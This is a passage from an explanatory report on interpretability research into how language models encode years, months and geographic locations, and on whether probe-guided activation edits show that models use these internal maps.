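In Wikipedia, about half of M's eigenvalues are negative, and a single set of vectors can't reproduce the patterns that go with negative eigenvalues. Word2vec can, because it trains a second set of vectors for the neighbouring words. The square root then applies to the absolute value of λ. Karkada and colleagues ignore this in most of their predictions, so they usually get the overall size of the waves wrong but the shapes and relative sizes right.

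### The assumption about distance

The central assumption is that the association between two words on a timeline or map depends only on how far apart they are:

Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ C(distance between i and j)

If the association between two years depends only on how far apart they are, 1850 and 1860 are as strongly associated as 1950 and 1960. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because shifting both years by the same amount leaves the association unchanged.

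They checked this assumption on 3.37 million English Wikipedia articles, counting words up to 16 places apart and giving closer pairs more weight. For both months and years, the association fell roughly exponentially with separation. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) reports a separate check on text8, a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia. The average association between months at each separation predicted the associations of individual pairs with an R² of 0.87. The assumption holds less well for the years of the two world wars, which unusually many articles cover.

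The evidence for places is weaker. Karkada and colleagues assumed that co-occurrence between American states falls exponentially with distance, and they chose the parameters by eye. Borders are the obvious reason to doubt that co-occurrence depends only on distance. Seattle is slightly closer to Vancouver than to Portland, but American newspapers probably mention it with Portland more often.

### Three years on a curve

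An example with three years shows how to get a timeline from such a table. Suppose each year has an association of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the next year and 0.25 with the year after that.

| | 1900 | 1901 | 1902 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1901 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1902 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

The differences between years matter here, so the next step is to centre the table by subtracting the row and column averages from each entry and adding back the overall average.

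| | 1900 | 1901 | 1902 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.444 | −0.139 | −0.306 |
| 1901 | −0.139 | 0.278 | −0.139 |
| 1902 | −0.306 | −0.139 | 0.444 |

Multiplying the centred table by (−1, 0, 1) gives (−0.75, 0, 0.75), which is the same pattern times 0.75. This is the strongest pattern, and it puts the years in order and evenly spaced, as on a timeline. The only other pattern, (1, −2, 1), has an eigenvalue of about 0.417 and separates the middle year from the two at the ends. Scaling each pattern to length one and multiplying it by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the positions of the years.

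| Year | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | −0.61 | 0.26 |
| 1901 | 0 | −0.53 |
| 1902 | 0.61 | 0.26 |

A linear probe can recover the year exactly as 1901 plus 1.63 times the first component, without using the second. The order came entirely from how strongly the years were associated with one another, since the table contained no dates.

The three points form a V instead of a straight line. Neighbouring years are 1 unit apart, so on a straight line 1900 and 1902 would be 2 units apart, but they are only 1.22 units apart because the association drops by 0.5 over the first year and by only 0.25 over the second. Years that are far apart are all nearly unrelated, so their vectors can't keep getting further apart, and the line has to bend.

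Statisticians knew about this bend long before language models. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) applied multidimensional scaling to 669 votes by 401 members of the US House of Representatives in 2005. The Democrats and the Republicans fell on two separate horseshoe-shaped curves. Diaconis and colleagues showed that members spaced evenly from left to right would produce sine and cosine patterns if their similarity fell exponentially with distance. An underlying order and a similarity that fades with distance are therefore enough to produce the bend, even without language or a neural network.

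### Slow waves first

With more years, there are more patterns, and they look like waves. Karkada and colleagues put a long run of evenly spaced years on a scale from −1 to 1 and let the association between years x and y be exp(−|x − y|/σ), where a larger σ means a slower fall. The components are then alternately sin(kx) and cos(kx), with the cosine shifted to average zero. The value of k, which sets how fast the wave oscillates, rises from each component to the next. The eigenvalues are

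λ = 2σ / (1 + σ²k²)

so the slowest waves are the strongest. The table shows the first four components for σ = 1, which means that the association falls to 37% over half the timeline. The last column is the R² of the best linear probe on all the components up to that row, with no noise.

| Component | Wave | Cycles across the timeline | Share of variation | R² for the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
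| 1 | Sine | 0.65 | 45% | 0.95 |
| 2 | Cosine | 1.05 | 20% | 0.95 |
| 3 | Sine | 1.56 | 9% | 0.99 |
| 4 | Cosine | 2.02 | 6% | 0.99 |

The slowest wave captures most of the variation in the year, but it is steep in the middle of the timeline and flat near the ends. On a timeline from 1900 to 2020, a probe using only this component would place 1990 at about 1997 and 2020 at about 1999. Adding the third component moves these estimates to 1991 and 2008, and still faster sine waves would bring them closer to the true years. The cosines don't help with the year because they have the same value at equal distances before and after the midpoint. They are useful for other questions, such as whether a year is near the middle of the period.

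On a map, each wave has a direction as well as a speed. The slowest waves separate broad regions, such as east from west, and faster ones separate smaller areas. A latitude probe adds up the waves that run from north to south.

### How many components a probe needs

Karkada and colleagues also derived a limit on the error of the best probe. For r components and a concept with D dimensions (one for a timeline, two for a map), the unexplained share of the variation satisfies

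1 − R² ≤ (6/π²) / [(r/V)^(1/D) − ½√D]

where V is 2 for one dimension and π for two. As r grows, the limit shrinks in proportion to r^(−1/D). Halving it takes about twice as many components on a timeline and four times as many on a map. About 13 components are enough to guarantee an R² of 0.9 in one dimension, compared with about 145 in two.

Maps need more components than timelines because they have many more waves at each frequency, running in every direction. Only waves exactly aligned with latitude or longitude help predict either coordinate, and the others still take up components. Gurnee and Tegmark's R² for Llama-2 also rose gradually as they added principal components, although many of those components reflected things other than location.

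The proof assumes that the timeline or map wraps around. This makes the coordinate harder to decode, because it has to jump from its highest value to its lowest where the ends meet, as longitude does at the date line, and smooth waves reproduce a jump poorly. On a loop, the slowest sine gives an R² of only 0.61, compared with 0.95 on the open timeline above. The limit is therefore very conservative for years, which don't wrap around.

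The limit also applies only to the items used in the fitting. Karkada and colleagues tested the limit on Wikipedia word vectors for the years 1900 to 2020, fitting plain least-squares probes on 60 randomly chosen years and testing them on the rest. As the number of components increased, the fitting error fell at about the predicted rate. The error on the held-out years rose to a sharp peak at 60 components, equal to the number of fitting years, but ridge regression removed this peak.

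### Tests on years and states

The theory predicts that plotting one component against another should give a Lissajous curve, the looping figure that two waves of different frequencies trace together. Karkada and colleagues compared the predicted curves with word vectors for the years 1700 to 2020. The vectors followed the curves closely, except for kinks at the two world wars.

They then took activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, for prompts such as "In the year 1776". These also formed a bent, open curve with the years in order. But the activations for years such as 1735, 1835 and 1935 were unusually similar, because the model splits a year into separate digits. A year's position therefore also depends on how it is written, an effect that co-occurrence between whole words can't explain.

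Most of these comparisons are visual, but Storan and colleagues measured the match for the months, which the theory predicts will form circles because the year repeats. Across the first four components, they found an average cosine of 0.96 between the months' predicted and actual positions in word vectors, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the months.

For geography, Karkada and colleagues used the 48 contiguous American states. States vary in size and don't form a grid, so the wave formulas don't apply exactly. Instead, the researchers filled a table with associations that depended only on the distance between the states' centres and computed its strongest patterns, which varied slowly across the country. The strongest patterns in Wikipedia word vectors, Gemma 2 2B and EmbeddingGemma (a Google text-embedding model) looked similar.

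This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak. The researchers left out Gemma's strongest pattern because it mainly separated states with two-token names, such as New York and North Dakota, from the others. Every prompt also contained the words "The location of the US state", which could have made geography more prominent. However, Gurnee and Tegmark found that such prompts made little difference in Llama-2.

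Coarse-to-fine patterns can also appear when association doesn't fall smoothly with distance. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) applies the same mathematics to nested categories, where association depends on how far apart two words are on a tree. Suppose Oslo, Bergen, Nairobi and Mombasa each have an association of 1 with themselves, 0.5 with the other city in their country, and 0.1 with the two cities in the other country. The pattern that separates Norway from Kenya, (1, 1, −1, −1), has an eigenvalue of 1.3, so it is stronger than the patterns that separate cities within a country, which have an eigenvalue of 0.5.

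Co-occurrence can make latitude decodable through distance or group membership. Barenholtz's results for cities around the world suggest that country membership contributes a lot. We can't tell how much from the states, because they all belong to one country. A better test would compare pairs of cities that are equally far apart, some in the same country and some in different countries.

### The circle of months without the months

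Karkada and colleagues next removed the counts that their explanation seemed to depend on. They changed the Wikipedia table so that any two months appeared together exactly as often as chance predicts, which set all 144 month-to-month entries of M to zero. They then computed a vector of 1,000 numbers for each word. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products of their vectors nearly matched the deleted associations. The researchers left May out when calculating the circle because its vector also reflects the verb "may".

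The circle remained because many other words vary with the season. "Ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "beach" does the opposite. January and February can get similar vectors because both appear near "ski", even if they never appear together.

To make this precise, Karkada and colleagues gave every seasonal word i its own peak time of year, tᵢ. At time t, the word's frequency is

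P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ))

where g is highest at zero and averages zero over the year. If the time of year is the only thing that connects two words, averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i)P(j)(1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ))

where K depends only on the gap between the two peaks. Translation symmetry now follows from the model and no longer has to be assumed.

The model also explains why the deletion made so little difference. The eigenvalues of the seasonal patterns grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the deletion only sets 144 entries to zero, so with enough seasonal words it barely affects the strongest patterns. Vectors as long as the whole vocabulary could have reproduced the 144 zeros, but vectors with 1,000 numbers can capture only strong patterns that many words share.

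A smaller experiment supports this account. Karkada and colleagues built vectors from a table containing only the months and a few other words, again with the month-to-month associations removed. Ten seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, and 100 recovered the circle very accurately. The error fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of seasonal words. The number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not recover the order. The experiment shows that direct associations between the months aren't needed to recover their order. It doesn't show how easily someone could find the seasonal words without knowing the calendar, because the researchers picked them for their association with the months in existing word vectors.

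The same argument should hold for geography, since "Tennessee" can link Memphis and Nashville the way "ski" links January and February. This would explain why Barenholtz found the geographic information in word vectors spread over so many weak associations. It also fits the finding that the standard methods did poorly on Avery and colleagues' equal-frequency texts, which had no regional vocabulary.

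Karkada and colleagues tried this deletion only with months, though. A simple test of the geographic version would be to remove every co-occurrence between two place names and then fit a coordinate probe.

### Measuring distance along the curve

If the vectors for a timeline lie on a bent curve, the straight-line distance between two of them is a poor guide to the number of years between them. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, suggest measuring along the curve instead. They scale all the vectors to length one and assume that, for nearby dates, cosine similarity depends only on the time between them, d:

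cos = g(d²)

where g equals 1 at zero and falls smoothly from there. For vectors of length one, the squared straight-line distance is 2 − 2cos. Over a short step, the distance is therefore about √(−2g′(0)) times d, where g′(0) is the slope of g at zero. Adding up many short steps gives the same constant times the total number of years, however much the curve bends.

Suppose the cosine between the unit vectors for two years d years apart is exp(−d²/200), so that years a decade apart have a similarity of 0.61. Each year then adds 0.1 to the length of the curve, and a century adds 10. The ends of the century are only about 1.41 apart in a straight line because their vectors are almost at right angles, so the curve has to fold through many dimensions.

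The exponential association in Karkada and colleagues' theory doesn't strictly meet this assumption, because it has a sharp corner at zero. Over short gaps, the distance between vectors grows with the square root of the time between them, so adding more dates in between would lengthen the curve without limit. Real vectors contain a limited number of waves, which smooths out the corner, so the two accounts are compatible in practice.

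Modell and colleagues tested their idea on the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small. They isolated the features for years with a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into component features. To estimate distance along the curve, they linked each year to its nearest neighbours and measured the shortest path through the links. The order was almost perfect, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but later years were further apart than earlier ones.

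The distances fitted the scale log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year OpenAI released GPT-2, much better than even spacing, with a correlation of 0.99. On this scale, 1989 to 1999 takes up 4.6 times as much of the curve as 1900 to 1910. Modell and colleagues chose the scale after even spacing had failed, so the exact formula needs testing on other models. The uneven spacing itself is a problem for translation symmetry, under which every decade should take up the same length. The spacing is likely uneven because GPT-2's training text discussed recent years more often and in more detail.

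Dates within a year gave a more regular result. In a text-embedding model from OpenAI, distances around the loop from January to December correlated at 0.97 with the number of days between dates. For this result, Modell and colleagues first had to reduce the vectors to a few principal components. The components they dropped often had a clear structure of their own, so the model evidently represents more about a date than its place in the calendar.

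### From word vectors to language models

The proofs cover word vectors, whose training depends only on which pairs of words appear together, whereas language models are trained on whole passages. Karkada and colleagues expect much of the theory to carry over to language models, partly because earlier research found that these models learn simple statistics about word pairs before more complicated ones.

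The most detailed evidence that it carries over comes from work on the night sky. Storan and colleagues extended the theory to a sphere, where the waves are spherical harmonics. The three slowest are the x, y and z coordinates that jacob_drori used for the globe, and the next five vary about twice as fast. They reanalysed activations that Berdnikov and Liokumovich had collected for 188 stars and constellations by prompting models about which objects are close together in the sky. In Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, the first four components mostly matched the slowest waves and the next four mostly matched the second group. The order was the same in five of the seven models.

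The matching text statistics were much harder to find. In text8, the association between the names of two sky objects barely correlated with their closeness in the sky (0.01), because most of the names have other, more common meanings. Storan and colleagues tried 24 astronomy books and kept the four in which the correlation was significant. Vectors from these four books matched the true positions with an average cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.92 for Mistral and 0.22 for shuffled positions. Simulations suggested that 32 to 64 times as much text of the same kind would close the gap.

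A large model was probably trained on that much text about stargazing. But it was also trained on far more text in which "Aries" is a star sign and "Mercury" is a metal or a singer, and counts pooled over all of it would obscure the map of the sky. The model must somehow keep the astronomical uses separate, and the theory doesn't describe how.

"May" is a simpler case of the same problem. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B only the names of the months, "May" did not fit the circle in any layer. When they wrote "The month of the year is May", the distortion gradually shrank across the layers. A theory that gives each word a single position can't explain this correction.

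Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, measured the average attention from each word to each other word across a large body of text. They did this for each attention head, the unit that brings in information from other tokens. These averages predicted how the typical activation for each word changes from layer to layer, in models from GPT-2 to Qwen3-14B. Predictions built from co-occurrence were less accurate. However, the averages correlated strongly with co-occurrence, which may be why the theory works as well as it does in language models.

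Adler and colleagues also replaced the attention in three Pythia models with its averages at different stages of training. Early on, this made no difference to how well the models predicted text. A difference appeared around the time the models learned to copy and continue patterns from earlier in a passage, and it kept growing. Co-occurrence therefore probably explains how a model's geometry begins better than it explains how a fully trained model handles a particular name in a particular sentence.

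## Interventions on place

Counts of neighbouring words help explain why a probe can find latitude in a language model, but they can't show whether the model uses that information. To find out, researchers have switched off single neurons, pushed a city's activation towards another location, and swapped part of one city's activation for part of another's. Many of these edits changed the model's answers. But no experiment has yet made a model answer as if a town had moved a given distance within its own country, which an internal map would allow.

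### Space neurons

Each layer of Llama-2 contains a small network of thousands of neurons. A neuron's input weights determine how it responds to an activation, and its output weights determine what it adds to that activation. A latitude probe is a list of weights of the same length, so Gurnee and Tegmark used cosine similarity to look for neurons whose input or output weights pointed in a similar direction to the probe.

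Gurnee and Tegmark multiplied the model's saved activations by the weights of certain neurons, and the results tracked the true locations of cities and natural landmarks. They called these space neurons, and found time neurons in the same way. A neuron's weights come from next-word training alone, whereas a probe is fitted to labelled coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore considered the neurons "very strong evidence" that the model has learned spatial features and uses them.

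The neurons make it less likely that the geography came from the probe rather than the model. But the search for them started from the probe, so if the latitude direction mostly separates countries, the neurons most similar to it will probably separate countries too.

Gurnee and Tegmark also ablated two of the space neurons. They ran Llama-2-7B on Wikipedia articles about places and recent artworks with one neuron set to zero, and listed the ten points in the text where the loss rose most. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a rise of 2.1 means this probability fell to about an eighth of what it was. The table shows some of the largest rises.

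| Neuron in layer 20 | Subject of the text | Next token | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7573 | Climate of Bom Jesus, a dry tropical savanna | Aw | 2.11 |
| 7573 | A tropical monsoon climate | Am | 2.04 |
| 7573 | The month when a dry season ends | March | 1.96 |
| 7423 | Mount Etna, a tall volcano | Europe | 1.97 |
| 7423 | Species found only on Tenerife | Europe | 1.51 |
| 7423 | A very long aluminium rolling mill | Western | 1.22 |

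Aw and Am, two Köppen codes for tropical climates, account for seven of the first neuron's ten cases. The other three concern seasons or temperatures, including a place where January averages about 26 °F (−3 °C), so the neuron doesn't respond only to the tropics. It could equally be responding to latitude or to climate. Comparing its responses to Khartoum and Manila would help to tell which, because the cities are within a degree of latitude of each other, but Khartoum is in a desert and Manila has monsoon rains.

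The second neuron looks more like a regional label. "Europe" was the next word in five of its ten cases, and "Western" and "Southern" probably began the names of parts of Europe. The most telling case is Tenerife, which writers place in Europe because it belongs to Spain, although its coordinates alone would suggest Africa. It lies about 300 km off the African coast and more than 1,000 km from mainland Spain.

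These lists show which predictions a neuron can affect, but not how much it affects predictions on average. Gurnee and Tegmark ablated two time neurons in the same way, but they didn't report ablating randomly chosen neurons, some of which might affect climate codes just as much.

### Moving a city along the probe's gradient

Two months later, *More than Correlation* described edits to whole activations. The researchers used DeBERTa-v2, a relative of BERT with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-Neo, a next-word predictor with 1.3 billion. The cities came from 100 countries, and the researchers added each city's district to its name, as in "London, Ontario".

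They started with a probe that predicts coordinates from an activation h. Its loss L measures how far the prediction is from a chosen target, and the gradient ∂L/∂h is the change to h that would increase the loss fastest. To move a city towards the target, they repeatedly subtracted the gradient:

h ← h − η ∂L/∂h

Here η sets the size of each step. The invented probe from the start of this report has weights 10, −5 and 2. It put Rome, whose activation was (4, 0, 2), at 44 degrees north instead of 42. If L is the squared error, the gradient is 2 × (44 − 42) × (10, −5, 2), or (40, −20, 8). With η = 0.001, one step changes the activation to (3.96, 0.02, 1.992) and the predicted latitude to about 43.5. More steps bring it close to 42. Adding the gradient instead of subtracting it moves the predicted latitude further north with each step.

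In the first experiment, the researchers trained a separate classifier to predict a city's country from the model's last layer. They then edited the activations in an earlier layer and let the model process the result. The classifier became more accurate as they moved cities towards their true locations, and less accurate as they moved them away. Adding random noise did not change its accuracy.

This shows that the edits persist through the later layers in a form that a country classifier can use, but not that the model had been using coordinates. The edits supplied each city's true location, which nearly determines its country, so they may have given the classifier information that the activation lacked. An edit along a direction that mostly separates countries would have the same effect. The researchers also added the classifier themselves, so its predictions were not GPT-Neo's.

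They next edited the activation for Tokyo so that the probe placed it at the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores rose for Argentina and Brazil and fell for Japan, China and South Korea, but Japan still had the highest score. The pattern across neighbouring countries fits a map, but a feature that distinguishes South America from East Asia would also produce it. Either way, most of what identified Tokyo as Japanese must have been outside the part of the activation that the probe used.

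### Why moving away did so much more damage

The second experiment tested the model's own predictions. The researchers gave GPT-Neo a city's name followed by "is located in the country of", edited the activation in layer 12 of 24 at the last token of the city's name, and checked whether the model predicted the first token of the correct country's name. The table shows the changes after 80 steps.

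| Measure | Towards the true location | Away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.0018 | −0.4959 |
| Correct answer among the top five | +0.0035 | −0.6984 |
| Score of the correct answer | +0.0118 | −9.25 |

If the other scores stay the same, a rise of 0.0118 improves the odds of the correct answer by about 1%, and a fall of 9.25 divides them by about 10,000. The researchers repeated the edits towards the true location 100 times with different random seeds and consistently found the tiny improvement. They concluded that language models learn and use an internal model of space. They thought better locations barely helped because GPT-Neo was already performing near its best, while removing spatial information made it perform much worse.

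The first half of that explanation is hard to accept. Moving away reduced accuracy to nearly zero, so about half the answers must have been wrong before any edit. Some of those errors may have had nothing to do with location. For example, the model might have continued with "the" instead of a country's name. Still, if GPT-Neo relied on the coordinates that the probe reads, correcting them should have fixed more than about one city in 550.

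The second half overlooks the size of the pushes. With a linear probe and a squared-error loss, each step towards the target multiplies the remaining error in a coordinate by (1 − c), and each step away multiplies it by (1 + c), where

c = 2η‖w‖²

and w is the list of probe weights for that coordinate. Suppose c is 0.05. Eighty steps towards the target then remove 98% of the error, after which there is almost nothing left to correct. Eighty steps away multiply the error by about 50. A city that the probe had put five degrees too far north would end up about 250 degrees too far north, which isn't anywhere on Earth.

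A nonlinear probe or a loss measured in kilometres would give different numbers. But a move towards a nearby target stops when it arrives, while a move away can go much further. The edits away from the true location also replaced spatial information with wrong and possibly impossible values, rather than removing it as the researchers said. A change that large could damage an activation even if its direction had nothing to do with geography.

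A control could separate these explanations, but the researchers used random noise only with the country classifier, not with GPT-Neo's own predictions. Random noise is also a weak control because GPT-Neo's activations have 2,048 numbers, so a random push puts on average only 1/2,048 of its squared length along any one direction and can miss nearly everything that later layers use. A push of the same length along another easily decoded property, such as a city's population, would be a much stronger control.

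It would also help to know which countries GPT-Neo named after the edits. If the wrong answers were countries near each city's new position, that would be good evidence that the direction encodes location. A collapse in accuracy shows only that the edited activations no longer led to the right answer. The study gives reasonable evidence that the directions a coordinate probe uses overlap with ones that affect answers about countries. Because location and country are so closely correlated, it can't show that the model uses anything finer than the country.

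### Changing a stated latitude or longitude

Later experiments on Llama-2 changed the model's numeric answers. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) asked the model questions such as "What is the latitude of Küsnacht?" They fitted directions for latitude, longitude, population, elevation and two kinds of date, using 1,000 well-known places or people for each. They used partial least squares, which finds the few directions in the activations that vary most closely with the model's own answers.

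They then pushed the activations of 100 held-out items along each direction in 80 steps of increasing strength. To stop later layers from undoing the edit, they applied it to five consecutive layers and up to four tokens. They scored each direction by the rank correlation between the strength of the push and the number in the answer.

In the 13B model, the correlation was 0.55 for longitude, compared with 0.84 for year of birth. So pushing along the longitude direction tended to change the stated longitude the right way, but much less reliably than the equivalent push did for year of birth. The jump from 180° to −180° at the date line may partly explain the weaker result.

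The elevation result gives a reason to doubt that these directions are specific to one property. Elevation was harder to predict from activations than the other five properties, with an R² of 0.43 compared with at least 0.79, yet its correlation with the push was 0.88. A general direction for larger or smaller numbers could produce that result. The population given for Zittau, a small German town, jumped from 40,000 to 10 million at the first step up and eventually reached 7.5 billion.

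Pushes along one property's direction also changed answers about others. In the 7B model, the average correlation was 0.65 for the intended property and 0.53 for the rest. The gap was wider in the 13B model, at 0.85 and 0.58. Some of the overlap reflects real patterns, such as the tendency of high places to have few inhabitants. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model also relies more on a shared representation of numerical size. Therefore, even if the stated latitude rises with the push, the model may not be representing the place as farther north.

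*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an edit can change one fact about a city without changing the others. Its data cover 3,552 cities and give each one's country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. One example replaces part of the model's activation for Paris with the same part from Tokyo. A successful swap changes the model's answer to "Paris is in the continent of" from Europe to Asia but leaves its answer to "People in Paris speak" unchanged. Each method's score is the average of its success rates on these two kinds of test.

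The best method learned which part of the activation to swap by training on swaps. On names it had not trained on, it scored 60% with Llama-2-7B, averaged over cities and four other types of entry. A method based on linear probes scored 49%, and swapping the whole activation scored 41%. Probes evidently aren't the best way to find what a model uses, which is another reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from weak results of edits along a probe's direction.

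Even the best method could not separate latitude from longitude, or country from language. On a map with two straight axes, moving a place north needn't change its longitude. If the model instead locates cities mainly by region, changing the region changes both coordinates. The result is slight evidence against a simple coordinate grid. It is only slight because both answers are numbers in degrees and may share a mechanism for producing them, and because Huang and colleagues edited only the last token of the name, one layer at a time.

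It may be possible to change a city's latitude and keep its country, since country and latitude were not among the pairs singled out as hard to separate. The swaps don't show how this would affect the city's distances or neighbours, because the questions covered only the six listed facts.

### Distances from British towns

In *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching*, De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 2 2B prompts about 249 towns and cities, all in Britain. Each prompt said the place was "located near the city of" and left the model to name the city. A second set of prompts replaced "near" with one of 20 distances, from five miles to a thousand. They then inserted the outputs of the model's small networks from a "near" prompt into the matching distance prompt, five layers at a time, and measured how much closer this brought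 the model's next-word predictions to those for "near".

The insertion had its strongest effect in the first layers, at the end of the number, for example at "hundred" in "two hundred miles". Longer distances generally had larger effects, but "a hundred miles" and "a thousand miles" were exceptions, perhaps because people often use them loosely. So the stated distance affects which cities the model predicts.

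The experiment doesn't show whether those cities are at the right distance. A model could learn that "near" and "two hundred miles from" precede different names without working out any positions. Britain is only about 600 miles long, so the longest distances have no correct answer within the country. De Sabbata and colleagues describe the results as preliminary. They changed the wording about distance rather than the activation for the town, so they also didn't test whether the town's location matters.

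### Layouts described in a prompt

Other interventions target the layout of a scene described in the prompt. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, gave a small Llama-3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table", added a direction for another relation, and asked where the object was. The answer matched the added direction in 74% of 600 trials. The edit always worked for "above", "below" and "left", but only 5% of the time for "behind". Such an edit might only make the word for the new relation more likely, without changing how the model represents the scene.

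*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used longer problems, such as finding a final position after a series of moves. Replacing activations in the middle layers shifted the answers towards the position represented by the replacement activations. Removing the features most relevant to location cut accuracy by 14.5%, while removing unrelated features barely changed it. Accuracy fell by 29% on problems about which way someone is facing, but this result is less convincing because the models were already near chance on those problems and probes found almost no trace of the direction.

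These experiments suggest that a model can build and use a temporary layout from the text in its prompt. Using a stored location for Lyon is a different ability, because the prompt contains only the city's name.

### What a decisive test would look like

The best template comes from a much simpler model that other researchers had trained from scratch on random taxi routes through Manhattan. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, chose pairs of intersections that were each one move from the same destination but required different moves to reach it. When the taxi arrived at one intersection, they subtracted its typical activations and added those of the other. If the model uses the taxi's position to choose moves, it should now choose the move that leads to the destination from the second intersection.

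The model did so in 93% of 200 cases with the edit, in 8% with the patterns of random intersections, and never without an edit. The random patterns are a fair control because they also represent real positions. Edits along the directions from a linear probe succeeded at most 59% of the time, although the probe identified the current intersection with 98% accuracy.

Latitude and longitude could also be decoded from the intersection patterns, with an R² of 0.988, but Beckmann and colleagues point out that they did not show that the model uses them. The model could instead treat each intersection as a separate item with its own list of legal moves. They found better evidence that the model uses direction, which a separate feature represents as the bearing of the destination. Setting this feature to north or south made the taxi head that way, and removing it left the moves legal but made distant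 destinations much harder to reach.

A similar test on a language model should move a town within one country. For example, researchers could fit directions for north and west using only French towns, then test on other towns whether edits along these directions leave the country and language unchanged. If the model uses a map, moving Lyon 220 km in each direction should change its answers to match the new position.

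| Question about Lyon | No edit | Moved north | Moved west |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to Paris | 390 km | 220 km | 340 km |
| Distance to Marseille | 280 km | 500 km | 380 km |
| North or south of Dijon? | South | North | South |
| East or west of Paris? | East | East | West |
| Nearest large city beyond its suburbs | Saint-Étienne | Dijon | Limoges |
| Country | France | France | France |

A damaged activation would be very unlikely to produce this pattern, and a country label can't produce it. The questions about distance are also relevant to Ernest Davis's bet against the Llama-2 map. The control edits should be as large as the real ones and stay within the range of ordinary activations. Good candidates are directions for population and the difference between two French towns at the same latitude, which should not change the north–south answers.

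Features for French regions could still produce some of these answers, since moving Lyon that far takes it into another region. Smaller steps would help test this, because the stated distance to Paris should fall gradually as Lyon moves north if the model uses continuous coordinates, but stay level and then drop suddenly if it uses regional labels. The model has probably memorised Lyon's distance from Paris, so an obscure town, or an invented one that the prompt places in France, may be a better choice.

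Some existing questions help show whether a model is using a city's country or its location. In *GPSBench*, models tended to put Toronto north of Portland, Oregon, because Canada is north of the United States, but Portland is almost two degrees further north. When the prompt included both cities' coordinates, accuracy on questions of this type rose from 70% to 100%, though the full set has only 22 questions. An intervention could move Toronto five degrees south in the model's internal representation while keeping it in Canada. If the model compares countries, it should still put Toronto north of Portland, but if it compares locations, it should switch to putting Portland further north.

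Another check uses the model's existing errors and needs no edit. Williams (2025) argues in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that a match between a model's activations and the world counts as representation only if it helps explain why the model succeeds at a task. If the match does help explain this success, the model should make corresponding mistakes about places it puts in the wrong position. For example, if a probe puts a town 200 km too far north, the model should underestimate the town's distance from cities in the north when asked.

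A negative result would be harder to interpret than a positive one. The edit might miss the part of the activation that the model uses, so researchers could repeat the test with directions learned from swaps, which worked better than probes in Llama-2. Later layers might also recover the original location from other tokens in the name. Editing several layers and tokens together, as Heinzerling and Inui did, would reduce this risk.

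## Interventions on time

Dates are easier to test than places because a model can state a date as a single number. A researcher can edit an activation, ask the model for the year, and check whether the answer moved in the intended direction. Several groups have shifted stated years this way, and others have changed verb tenses or made a model write in the English of 1600. It is less clear whether any of these edits changes a position on a timeline inside the model, because pushing the model towards larger numbers or another period's vocabulary could often give the same result.

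### One neuron and three works

Gurnee and Tegmark found time neurons by comparing neurons' weights with those of a date probe, as they did for place. The activity of neuron L19.3610 (number 3610 in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B) correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. The researchers gave the model the title and creator of a famous work, followed by "was written in 19", and fixed the neuron's activity at a chosen value on every token. Llama-2 writes numbers one digit at a time, so the next token gives the decade, such as "7" for the 1970s.

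The researchers set the neuron to a range of values for one song, one film and one book. For comparison, they set neurons 0 to 8 of the same layer to the same range of values. Changing the original neuron's value changed the predicted decade for all three works. They published the probabilities as curves but gave no figures for the size of the change. They claimed only that the prediction changed, not that the decade rose steadily with the neuron's value.

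This shows control of the output, and it is striking that one neuron among about 11,000 in its layer can do it. But nine arbitrary neurons are a weak comparison, since most neurons probably have little to do with digits. Neurons that strongly affect digits but don't track dates would be a better comparison. The researchers also fixed the neuron's value on the final "19", where the model picks the next digit, so the neuron could make an "8" more likely without changing anything the model represents about the song. Fixing it only on the title would have been a stricter test. Three famous works are also too few to estimate how often the edit succeeds.

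Gurnee and Tegmark ablated two time neurons in the same way as the space neurons, which gives a better idea of what such neurons do in ordinary text. The table shows some of the ten largest increases in loss for each neuron.

| Neuron | Subject of the text | Next token | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9387, layer 18 | The album of a single from June 1993 | He | 2.25 |
| 9387, layer 18 | A song listed after "Like A Prayer" | Express | 1.48 |
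| 9387, layer 18 | A duo's 1991 album | Joy | 1.25 |
| 3610, layer 19 | The title of a debut album, *Louder!* | ! | 1.08 |
| 3610, layer 19 | The *Carry On* films, "1958–19" | 7 | 0.91 |
| 3610, layer 19 | A mixtape from "201" | 8 | 0.87 |

For neuron 9387, nine of the ten tokens begin the title of a song or album, and seven of the passages mention a date between 1991 and 1993. It seems to help the model recall titles from the early 1990s. For neuron 3610, two of the affected tokens were digits of years, which fits the first experiment, but seven others were parts of titles. Titles were common in these articles, so the lists may exaggerate the importance of titles to these neurons. Still, both neurons could be responding to the pop culture of a period as easily as to a date.

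### Shifting a birth year

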